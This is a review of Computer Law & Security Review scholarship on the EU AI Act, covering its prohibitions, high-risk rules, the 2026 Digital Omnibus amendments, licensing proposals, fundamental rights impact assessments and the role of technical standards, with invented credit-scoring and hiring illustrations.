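# Computer Law &amp; Security Review articles on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

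## The journal, the Act and its successive texts

*Computer Law & Security Review* (CLSR) is a peer-reviewed journal of technology law, founded in 1985 and now published by Elsevier. Its readers include practising lawyers and companies as well as academics. In recent years its contributors have written about the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Some contributors have argued that the Act should require stricter checks before anyone uses a risky system. Others have argued that technical standards should not be used to settle questions of value, or that the Act should divide its duties among the companies that build AI and those that adapt it.

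Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) published a much-cited early critique of the Act, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, in *Computer Law Review International*, a different journal with a similar name. They accepted different rules for different levels of risk but argued that some provisions would have surprising legal effects and others would largely fail to achieve their stated goals. They worried more about weak enforcement and the chance that a single EU rulebook would stop national governments from making legitimate AI policy.

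### What the Act requires

Most regulators have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. It modelled them on product safety law, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. As a result, the vocabulary suits physical products better than software. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in a professional capacity. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, and the company that sells it is the provider.

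Article 5 of the current text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists ten banned practices. They include manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or students other than for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abducted people or averting an imminent threat to life.

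High-risk systems are lawful, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, courts and elections.

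Article 6(3) then lets some Annex III systems out again. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
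- it performs a preparatory task for one of the assessments that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. No authority has to agree beforehand, though national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

For systems that stay in the high-risk class, Articles 9 to 15 set seven requirements:

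- **Article 9, risk management:** identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Article 10, data governance:** use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** write down, before marketing, how the system meets the requirements.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
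- **Article 13, transparency to deployers:** supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it.

Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For almost all Annex III uses, the provider does this alone. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU regulation that amended the Act, confirm that among those uses only biometric systems can currently require a "notified body", an independent assessor. Phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" are imprecise, and the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, to supply the detail.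 A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law.

Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. The assessment sets out who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what the deployer will do if it does.

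Below the high-risk class, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious, generators of synthetic content must mark their output in machine-readable form, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally say so. The Act leaves systems outside these groups largely unregulated. Their providers and deployers need only support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the 2026 amendment softened this duty, they had to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

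The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately, because a model that can perform many different tasks has no single use by which to classify it. Providers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk arising from the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations).

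Enforcement follows the same split. National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, supervise most AI systems. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusively supervises general-purpose models and some systems that a company builds on its own model or that form part of a very large online platform. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority.

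### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The two then negotiated with the Commission in a "trilogue" and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. The largest addition to the proposal was the chapter on general-purpose models, which came from the Council and the Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

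The 2024 law was to apply in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The duties for Annex III systems were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both sets of duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

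The main differences between the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and the amended law are these:

| | 2021 proposal | 2024 law | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibitions** | Four: subliminal manipulation; exploiting vulnerabilities; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification by police, with exceptions | Eight: social scoring extends to private actors; adds crime prediction based solely on profiling, face scraping, emotion inference at work and in education, and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Ten: adds AI-generated intimate material without consent, and child sexual abuse material |
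| **High-risk test** | Regulated products that need third-party assessment, and their safety components; all Annex III uses, without exemption | Same two routes, but Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions; never where the system profiles people | Article 6(3) unchanged; narrower meaning of "safety component"; machinery moves to its own sectoral law |
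| **FRIA** | None | Article 27: public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain credit and insurance uses | Same duty; deployers may cross-refer to their data protection impact assessment or include parts of it |
| **General-purpose models** | No separate rules | Chapter V: duties for all providers, with more for systemic risk | Articles 51 to 55 unchanged; wider AI Office supervision of systems built on a company's own models |
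| **Application dates** | Most rules two years after entry into force | Bans 2 February 2025; models 2 August 2025; Annex III uses 2 August 2026; regulated products 2 August 2027 | New bans 2 December 2026; Annex III uses 2 December 2027; regulated products 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces that the two new bans now apply. They cover a provider if its system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatably produce it without major technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system to produce such material.

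Much of the academic debate concerns the high-risk rules, which do not yet bind anyone because the EU postponed them, including the FRIA requirement in Article 27. Some systems will remain exempt even once the rules apply. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The postponement therefore also gives providers more time to bring a product to market and keep it outside the rules.

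Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. This seems right for Annex III systems, since the test and nearly all of the requirements are unchanged. It is less convincing for regulated products. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to limit some of the Act's duties. Raposo's underlying complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is roughly the opposite of the case some authors have made in CLSR for stricter checks.

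### Which text each article discusses

Criticism of the Act may concern wording that has since changed, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's criticism of the 2021 proposal illustrates. The proposed ban on manipulation covered systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour and that caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. They argued that few vendors would admit to such an intention, and that the harm test missed harm that builds up slowly without any single serious event. The law as adopted covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the technique, which answers much of the first objection. It still requires harm, now "significant harm", so much of the second still applies. They also saw no clear logic in limiting the ban on social scoring to public authorities, and the legislators dropped that limit. Article 2(11)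 is a partial concession on national policy, since it allows member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers, but only on employers' use of AI.

The CLSR articles need the same check. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale analyse the proposal and argue for a licensing system in an article published online in November 2023, weeks before the trilogue deal. Under the proposal, every Annex III use counted as high-risk and no deployer had to carry out a FRIA. The final law loosened the high-risk rule and introduced a FRIA requirement, so their objections need testing against both changes. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt also address the proposal, in an article of March 2024, the month the Parliament endorsed the final text. Their subject, harmonised standards, has dated less because standards have the same basic role in the proposal and the final law.

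Alessandro Mantelero's August 2024 article on the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) deals with the Act as adopted. Article 27 has since changed in one way that affects how the assessment is done. The 2024 text said that the FRIA "shall complement" an existing data protection impact assessment, whereas deployers may now cross-refer to that assessment or copy parts of it into the FRIA. The duty to carry out a FRIA and the list of what it must contain have not changed.

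Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg's article dates from December 2025, four months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply and weeks after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The Omnibus left the core articles on those models unchanged but amended Article 25, which governs what happens when one company turns another's system into a high-risk one. The amended article spells out the help that the original provider owes, including technical documentation, warnings of known failures and access for testing. A provider can still avoid that obligation by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

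## The case for stricter checks before high-risk AI is used

Malgieri and Pasquale think conformity assessment is too weak a check on high-risk systems and want a public authority to license these systems. Mantelero works within the Act as adopted and sets out what an organisation would have to do for its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to protect people.

### Why fines and lawsuits come too late

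Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, start from the premise that enforcement after harm has occurred is weak. Regulators have fewer resources than the companies they supervise and often cannot see how a system reaches its results, so known abuses are probably a small part of the total. Court cases take years. A company that expects a small fine can treat it as a cost of doing business, and some injuries are too serious for money to remedy.

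Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that a late ban can do harm. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then against ChatGPT. They think both decisions were justified, but say that many users had grown dependent on the apps and suffered when they lost them. A regulator that acts late must either leave an unlawful system running or hurt people by withdrawing it. The logic is sound, but they offer little evidence. They cite two press reports about Replika, one of which is about a change to the chatbot's sexual role-play, not the ban.

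They do not think informing people solves the problem. People with jobs and families do not have time to check how thousands of companies use their data, and a passenger in someone else's car has no real chance to refuse the software that drives it. Consent also fails when other people bear the risk, since a driver might choose a car programmed to save its occupants by steering into a crowd.

Explanations help more, but for complex models it may be nearly impossible to say why they reached a particular decision. Even a good explanation only describes how a system works. Malgieri and Pasquale want a justification, which requires a norm and proof that the system meets it. A lender could explain that its model marks down applicants from certain postcodes without showing that this is lawful or fair.

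### What a licence would require

They then decide who must supply the proof. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, whoever controls the processing of personal data must show that it complies. They read this as a rebuttable presumption of illegality and apply it to AI, so that a high-risk system is unlawful until its developer proves otherwise. Putting the burden on the developer seems reasonable, since the developer knows the system best and profits from it. Under this rule, a system stays off the market when the evidence is inconclusive.

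To get a licence, a provider would have to show that its system meets five requirements: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. The article does not define them individually, but its discussion of the GDPR's principles suggests what they mean. Security means that the system does not create risks to people's digital or physical safety. Non-discrimination is part of a broader idea of fairness, which also rules out manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people. Accuracy applies to both the input data and the results. Appropriateness roughly matches the GDPR's limits on what data is used for and how much is collected. For example, an employer choosing the best candidate does not need to know an applicant's religion or marital status. Correctability requires that people have enough information to contest a decision and that the organisation has a procedure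 for answering them.

Malgieri and Pasquale would license specific uses of a technology as well as the technology itself. In one of their examples, researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have tiny tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license healthcare providers to use this for early diagnosis, but refuse a company that wanted to use it to discriminate. Similarly, they might allow facial recognition to match faces against a database of terrorists, but not to catch speeding drivers.

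The differences from the Act's own procedure are these:

| | Conformity assessment in the 2021 proposal | Malgieri and Pasquale's licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The provider, for most Annex III uses | A public authority |
| **What the provider must show** | The seven requirements of Articles 9 to 15 | The five licence requirements, read with the GDPR's principles |
| **What the public can see** | Authorities keep the documentation confidential | The justification, or a summary of it |
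| **What happens later** | Authorities can restrict or recall a system that breaks the rules | The same powers, with possible audits and licence renewals |

Malgieri and Pasquale call the proposal a "timid" version of the licensing they want. They describe conformity assessment as a check by specialist assessment bodies and even as a form of administrative pre-authorisation. This overstates the check for most Annex III uses, where no outside body examines the system before it goes on sale. The Act is therefore further from their licensing model than their account suggests.

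### Three criticisms of the proposal

They first object that the list of high-risk uses is rigid and leaves too much out. Their examples are chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric traits, for which the proposal mostly required only transparency. They point to a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged. The adopted Act partly addresses this objection by putting emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits on the high-risk list and banning some uses of both. Most chatbots and deepfakes are still subject only to disclosure requirements.

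Their second criticism is that the requirements include no principle of fairness and barely address discrimination, vulnerable people or imbalances of power. A system could also pass its conformity assessment without proof that it complied with the GDPR. The adopted Act requires providers to examine their data for bias and some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but Articles 9 to 15 still contain no general duty of fairness.

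The third concerns secrecy, because people who cannot see the justification for a system will struggle to contest its decisions, complain to an authority or sue. Transparency has improved only a little. Public authorities that use Annex III systems must register a summary of their FRIA's findings in the EU database, but the provider's technical file remains confidential.

### A phased start, and the objections

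Malgieri and Pasquale accept that licensing may look unworkable when companies of every size already use AI. They would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices. For example, a provider might have to demonstrate basic fairness, accuracy and validity once more than one million people use its system or are affected by it. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar threshold, placing extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

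The threshold fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If a system has to be justified only after it reaches a million people, it will already have created the dependence that made the Italian bans painful. Malgieri and Pasquale also recognize that a small company can do serious harm, for instance with software that scores students, so they speak of "nuanced" licensing and reject outright exemptions for small firms. They are unclear about how far licensing should eventually reach. In one place they would extend the duty of justification to all AI systems, but in their conclusion they say that it might never reach smaller companies and less menacing practices.

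They consider several objections:

- **No suitable regulator exists.** Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had complained that the bodies that write technical standards cannot judge questions of civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that such bodies would need money and new powers, but would use existing institutions until someone proposes better ones.
- **Licensing restricts free expression.** This matters mainly in the United States, where companies have argued that gathering and analysing data is protected speech. They compare a licence to a parade permit, which limits how people exercise a right in order to protect others, and expect weaker resistance in Europe.
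- **A company may win a licence and then break its promises.** They answer with audits, renewals and continued enforcement, since licensing would add to penalties after harm and not replace them.
- **Small firms will innovate less.** They rely on lighter duties for smaller companies, at least to begin with.

The first reply is the weakest because licensing depends on an authority able to judge the evidence. A licensing body that lacked expertise could approve bad systems and give them official credibility. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could pay for the staff, as drug companies' fees help to fund the US Food and Drug Administration. They leave the cost of a first version and the detailed grounds for refusing a licence to later work. They also do not estimate how long approval would take or how many useful systems it would delay. Malgieri and Pasquale make a good case that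 some harms need a check in advance, but they do not show that a licence would prevent more harm than a well-enforced conformity assessment.

### Mantelero and the fundamental rights impact assessment

The FRIA comes closer than any other part of the adopted Act to the justification Malgieri and Pasquale wanted, but the organisation using the system writes it and no authority has to approve it. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) traces the FRIA to two older practices.

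Companies have used human rights impact assessments for years, for example at mines, under principles that the United Nations adopted in 2011. The assessments cover a broad range of rights, but companies have often carried them out only after criticism and could decide for themselves what to do about the findings. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing starts. This assessment also covers other rights in theory, but Mantelero says organisations give them little attention in practice. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) combines the breadth of the human rights assessment with the timing and legal force of the data protection one.

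Mantelero credits the European Parliament with securing the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Parliament's version would have applied to every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It would have required a detailed plan for reducing harm and specific attention to vulnerable groups. Larger deployers would also have had to notify bodies such as equality and consumer agencies and give them six weeks to respond.

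The Council and the Commission pressed for the narrower duty that Article 27 now contains. That duty covers little beyond public services, credit and insurance, so a private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants will often be exempt. The software's provider must still consider fundamental rights in its own risk management, but it cannot know much about the workplace where the employer will use the software. Mantelero considers this mismatch a flaw.

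He also argues that the shorter text does not permit a shorter assessment. Article 27 requires the assessment to include the measures to be taken if risks "materialise", which a deployer might read as a plan for dealing with harm after it happens. On Mantelero's reading, a risk materialises as soon as someone designs a use of AI that could damage rights, so the deployer must act before anyone is hurt. This strains the ordinary meaning of "materialise", but the rest of Article 27 gives him better support, since it requires the assessment before first use and covers people "likely to be affected".

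He also worries about enforcement. The Act sets no specific fine for failing to carry out a FRIA, and member states may decide how far to fine public authorities, which are among the main bodies that must do one. He suggests that data protection authorities could fill the gap by using their existing powers to demand an impact assessment under the GDPR.

### The proposed template

Mantelero's template has three blocks. In the first, the deployer describes the system, its setting, the people it may affect and the rights at stake. The deployer must also ask whether it needs AI, and ask again at the end when it knows the risks.

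The second block analyses the risk to each right and decides what to do about it. Experts rate two things, likelihood and severity, and each has two parts:

- **Likelihood** combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk the harm would reach.
- **Severity** combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome and reverse it.

Mantelero's method uses four rating levels, from low to very high, and combines the ratings in a grid. He prefers words to numbers because nobody can measure discrimination the way they measure temperature. He also forbids an overall score, since strong protection of one right cannot compensate for damage to another.

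He supports these choices by criticising earlier models. A model that the Alan Turing Institute drew up for the Council of Europe rates exposure by the absolute number of people affected. A health system that discriminated against a country's 5,000 patients with a rare disease would receive the lowest exposure rating, even though it harmed all of them. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds up points for different issues into a single score, in which fundamental rights account for at most 20 of 126 points.

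The third block is participation by the people affected. Mantelero calls it underdeveloped, because the adopted Act only says in a recital that deployers "could involve" them.

### Illustration: a bank's credit-scoring system

The following bank, its findings and its ratings are invented. The bank wants to use AI to score personal loan applications. Article 27 applies because the system assesses people's creditworthiness.

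In the first block, the bank records that the system will score every applicant and that loan officers will usually follow the score. It compares the system with its existing affordability rules and finds that the system would approve more people who go on to repay. It identifies non-discrimination and data protection as the main rights at stake. Testing shows that the system often rejects recent immigrants who could afford the loan, because they have short credit histories in the country.

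In the second block, its experts rate each right separately:

| | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort to reverse | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-discrimination, at first** | High | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| **Non-discrimination, after changes** | Low | High | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| **Data protection** | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

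The bank cannot average the two rights or use its careful handling of data to excuse discrimination. It changes the model to accept rent and utility payments as evidence of reliability, tests it again and finds far fewer wrongful rejections. An appeals process would help but would not be enough by itself. Mantelero counts a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely, because relying on a remedy after the event means accepting that some people's rights will suffer.

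Even if the remaining risk is rated medium, the bank must reduce it further or show that a legal duty or a competing right justifies it. A duty to check that borrowers can repay might justify scoring itself, but would hardly justify wrongly rejecting immigrants. For the third block, the bank could ask consumer and migrant organisations what its tests had missed. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, and updates the assessment if the model or its customers change.

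The example also shows that the overall rating depends heavily on the bank's own experts. Mantelero lets them design the grid for each case, and a stricter grid would give medium likelihood and high severity a high overall rating. He asks the experts to record their choices, which helps outsiders criticise the result but does not make the experts independent of the bank.

Evidence that the method works is limited. Mantelero reports that experts at meetings in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara between 2022 and 2024 responded positively to how it combines ratings. The Catalan data protection authority held the Barcelona meeting for university ethics committees. This feedback suggests that the template is usable, but does not establish that two teams would rate the same system alike or that an assessment reduces harm.

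### What counts as high-risk

A licence or a FRIA protects people only if the law applies it to the right systems. With a closed list, companies know in advance whether they have duties, and an authority can enforce those duties without first arguing over how dangerous each product is. But a closed list misses harms nobody thought to include. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already there.

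Mantelero is more tolerant of the Annex III list than Malgieri and Pasquale are. He sees it as typical of a first law on a new technology, in which legislators tolerate some harm to encourage investment. He also points out that fundamental rights still apply to unlisted systems, so courts and data protection authorities can act against them. But this leaves victims relying on the remedies after harm that Malgieri and Pasquale consider inadequate.

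Exemptions narrow the list further. Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework*, counts about a dozen exceptions within Annex III on top of the four general ones in Article 6(3). For example, the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Clarke suspects that companies will build fraud detection into other products to avoid the high-risk label. Under a separate rule, a system that profiles people always stays high-risk. This should block many attempts to use the four general exemptions, including any by the bank in the illustration. Clarke concedes that most Annex III areas generally involve profiling, but finds it unclear whether the rule also overrides the exceptions within the list.

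Clarke's paper is a review draft on his own website, not a CLSR article, though CLSR published the framework it applies. The framework's 16 criteria produce a score out of 100. He gives the high-risk rules a "Very Bad Fail", with a bare pass for the process that produced them and lower marks for their content and likely results. He acknowledges that the scores are subjective, and they are less useful than his catalogue of exceptions. Some of his legal reading is also doubtful. He calls it a mystery whether anyone has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, although Article 16 expressly makes providers responsible.

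Clarke finds similar trouble in the Act's bans. The eight in the 2024 text contain more than 20 exclusions. He cites Neuwirth's 2023 work on how hard it is to define the boundaries of the proposed bans. The ban on inferring emotions, for instance, covers workplaces and education but not most other settings.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, try to clarify which systems are high-risk by interpreting Article 6 with practical examples. The consultancy Management Solutions reports in its summary, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, that they cover the meaning of "intended purpose", human involvement, AI agents and the Article 6(3) exemptions. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a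 final version by the end of 2026.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, so the guidelines could make it harder for a provider to argue that its system is not high-risk. That would address part of Clarke's complaint. The guidelines cannot help with the harms that worried Malgieri and Pasquale most, because those harms are not covered by the Act's list of high-risk uses and guidelines cannot add to that list.

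## The case against leaving value judgements to technical standards

The provider of a high-risk system must work out what the Act's requirements mean in practice. The Act sets no figure for acceptable accuracy or bias and leaves such detail to harmonised standards. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in CLSR that the bodies that write these standards lack the authority to decide questions such as what is fair.

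### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

The Commission starts the standard-setting process with a formal request. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, it sent the AI request on 22 May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. Both are private organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards with delegates from national standards bodies, and the drafts then go to public enquiry and a vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

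*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the standard gets its legal effect from that citation. Only a cited standard brings the presumption of conformity, under which a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The provider must still obey the law, but it no longer has to defend its own method in detail.

Standards are voluntary, so a provider can interpret the Act for itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this "easier said than done". They concluded that the real rule-making would probably happen in CEN and CENELEC, which the 2021 proposal did not mention.

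This arrangement is familiar from product safety, where manufacturers put a CE mark on goods to show that they meet EU rules. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the mark had never before covered compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can measure whether a toy contains too much lead, but they have no comparable way to determine how many qualified applicants a hiring system should be allowed to wrongly reject, or from which groups.

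Outsiders also struggle to see how the drafters reach their decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that CEN and CENELEC published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of the two bodies' code of conduct. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and said that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she suggested ways to make the process more open. Even if the process is well run, a committee of technical experts may be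 the wrong body to settle a dispute about equality.

### Three pathways

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) discuss what they call "hard normative questions". Answering one means choosing a particular interpretation of a contested idea such as equality, or deciding how far one interest should give way to another. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not kill people, but there is much less agreement about how much bias from past data is acceptable.

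On the first pathway, standard-setters answer these questions themselves. The main objection is that nobody elected them. Industry has great influence in standards bodies, and the technical nature of the work tends to exclude the public. Even a more diverse committee might not agree. The Commission's 52-member expert group on AI worked on ethics guidelines for nine months without agreeing on any uses of AI that the EU should ban. A general standard also cannot anticipate every setting, since a fair distribution of school places may differ from a fair distribution of loans.

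On the second pathway, standard-setters adopt whatever consensus they can find in laws and international agreements. Where they find none, they leave the question to the provider. Laux and colleagues expect this outcome because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has usually worked this way.

Their main historical example is ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility. ISO first considered a standard for certifying organisations, but issued guidance instead after an advisory group warned that ISO had no authority to set social obligations. Even identifying the existing consensus was difficult, as the drafters disagreed about the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty should not prevent action against serious risks. Some governments feared that the wording could influence international law, and only their intervention brought the text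 back to accepted principles.

ISO's work on AI is similar. Its 2021 report on bias describes ways to measure fairness but does not define it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, requires organisations to set their own requirements for data quality. A provider can therefore be certified after making the difficult choices alone. Laux and colleagues call the result a "false sense of safety". They also fear that the staff who use a system will be blamed for unfair decisions despite having had little say in its design.

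The evidence comes from a few ISO documents, some of which were meant only to inform. ISO/IEC 42001 is the strongest evidence because organisations can be certified against it. CEN and CENELEC have a different task, because their standards must support a binding law. ISO's practice is therefore a reasonable but not conclusive guide to what they will do.

### What ethical disclosure by default would require

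The third pathway is their own proposal. Standards would leave the acceptable level of bias open, but would require every provider to produce the evidence that others need to set it. The details would vary from standard to standard, but in outline a provider would have to:

- **test** the system for bias, using several measures of fairness, and apply methods that help to explain its decisions;
- **document** the data and the model, any impact assessments, and the ethical choices made during development, including how it made them;
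- **disclose** the results by default, and supply the documents to people with a stake in the system when they ask.

Those people would include the organisations that use the system, individuals affected by it, civil society groups, lawyers, judges and regulators. Laux and colleagues want "local" decision-makers to set the acceptable trade-offs, meaning people close to the particular use, such as the organisation deploying the system or the authority supervising it. They compare this to how hospitals and courts decide difficult cases. In a 2021 CLSR article with Chris Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt had similarly argued that courts should receive a standard set of statistics in discrimination cases, but that judges should still decide what the statistics mean.

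### Illustration: hiring from two groups

In an invented example, an employer uses AI to choose among 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B. In group A 50 people are qualified, and in group B 30 are. The employer considers two rules, each selecting 80 people. The first selects exactly the qualified applicants. The second selects 40 from each group, taking qualified people first.

| | Rule 1, group A | Rule 1, group B | Rule 2, group A | Rule 2, group B |
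|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **Qualified people selected** | 50 of 50 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| **Unqualified people selected** | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 70 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

Rule 1 makes no mistakes, but members of group A are much more likely to get a job. Rule 2 gives both groups the same chance, but rejects ten qualified people from group A and accepts ten unqualified people from group B.

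Better software cannot remove this conflict. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and a system selects a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones in both groups. The groups' selection rates then differ by (*t* − *f*) × (50% − 30%). This gap disappears only if *t* equals *f*, which means the system is as likely to select an unqualified applicant as a qualified one. As long as the groups differ in the share of members who are qualified, any system that does better than chance must have unequal selection rates or unequal error rates.

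Kattnig, Angerschmid and colleagues examine this kind of problem in their 2024 CLSR article, *Assessing trustworthy AI: Technical and legal perspectives of fairness in AI*. They compare technical methods of reducing bias with the requirements of EU law and conclude that few of the methods meet them. They consider group fairness, which compares results between groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Rule 2 equalises selection rates between the groups but treats equally qualified individuals differently.

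The law does not simply pick one of these measures. Rule 1 could lead to a claim of indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, though an employer could often justify choosing qualified people. Rule 2 might amount to direct discrimination against the ten people it rejects because of their group. The answer may also depend on what "qualified" means. If the employer requires a certificate that members of group B have had less chance to earn, hiring under Rule 1 will reflect that disadvantage.

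A standard that required equal selection rates would force every employer to use Rule 2, and one that required equal error rates would prohibit it. Under ethical disclosure by default, the provider would publish all the figures in the table and the employer would choose a rule, subject to discrimination law.

### Can local decision-makers use the disclosures?

A large employer with lawyers and statisticians could use the table, but a small firm might not understand it, and the full set of disclosures would be far longer. Understanding the figures also helps little if the employer cannot change the system. If the provider's product is fixed to Rule 1, an employer that prefers Rule 2 can only ask for changes or buy something else. The proposal would work better if standards also required providers to let customers adjust such settings.

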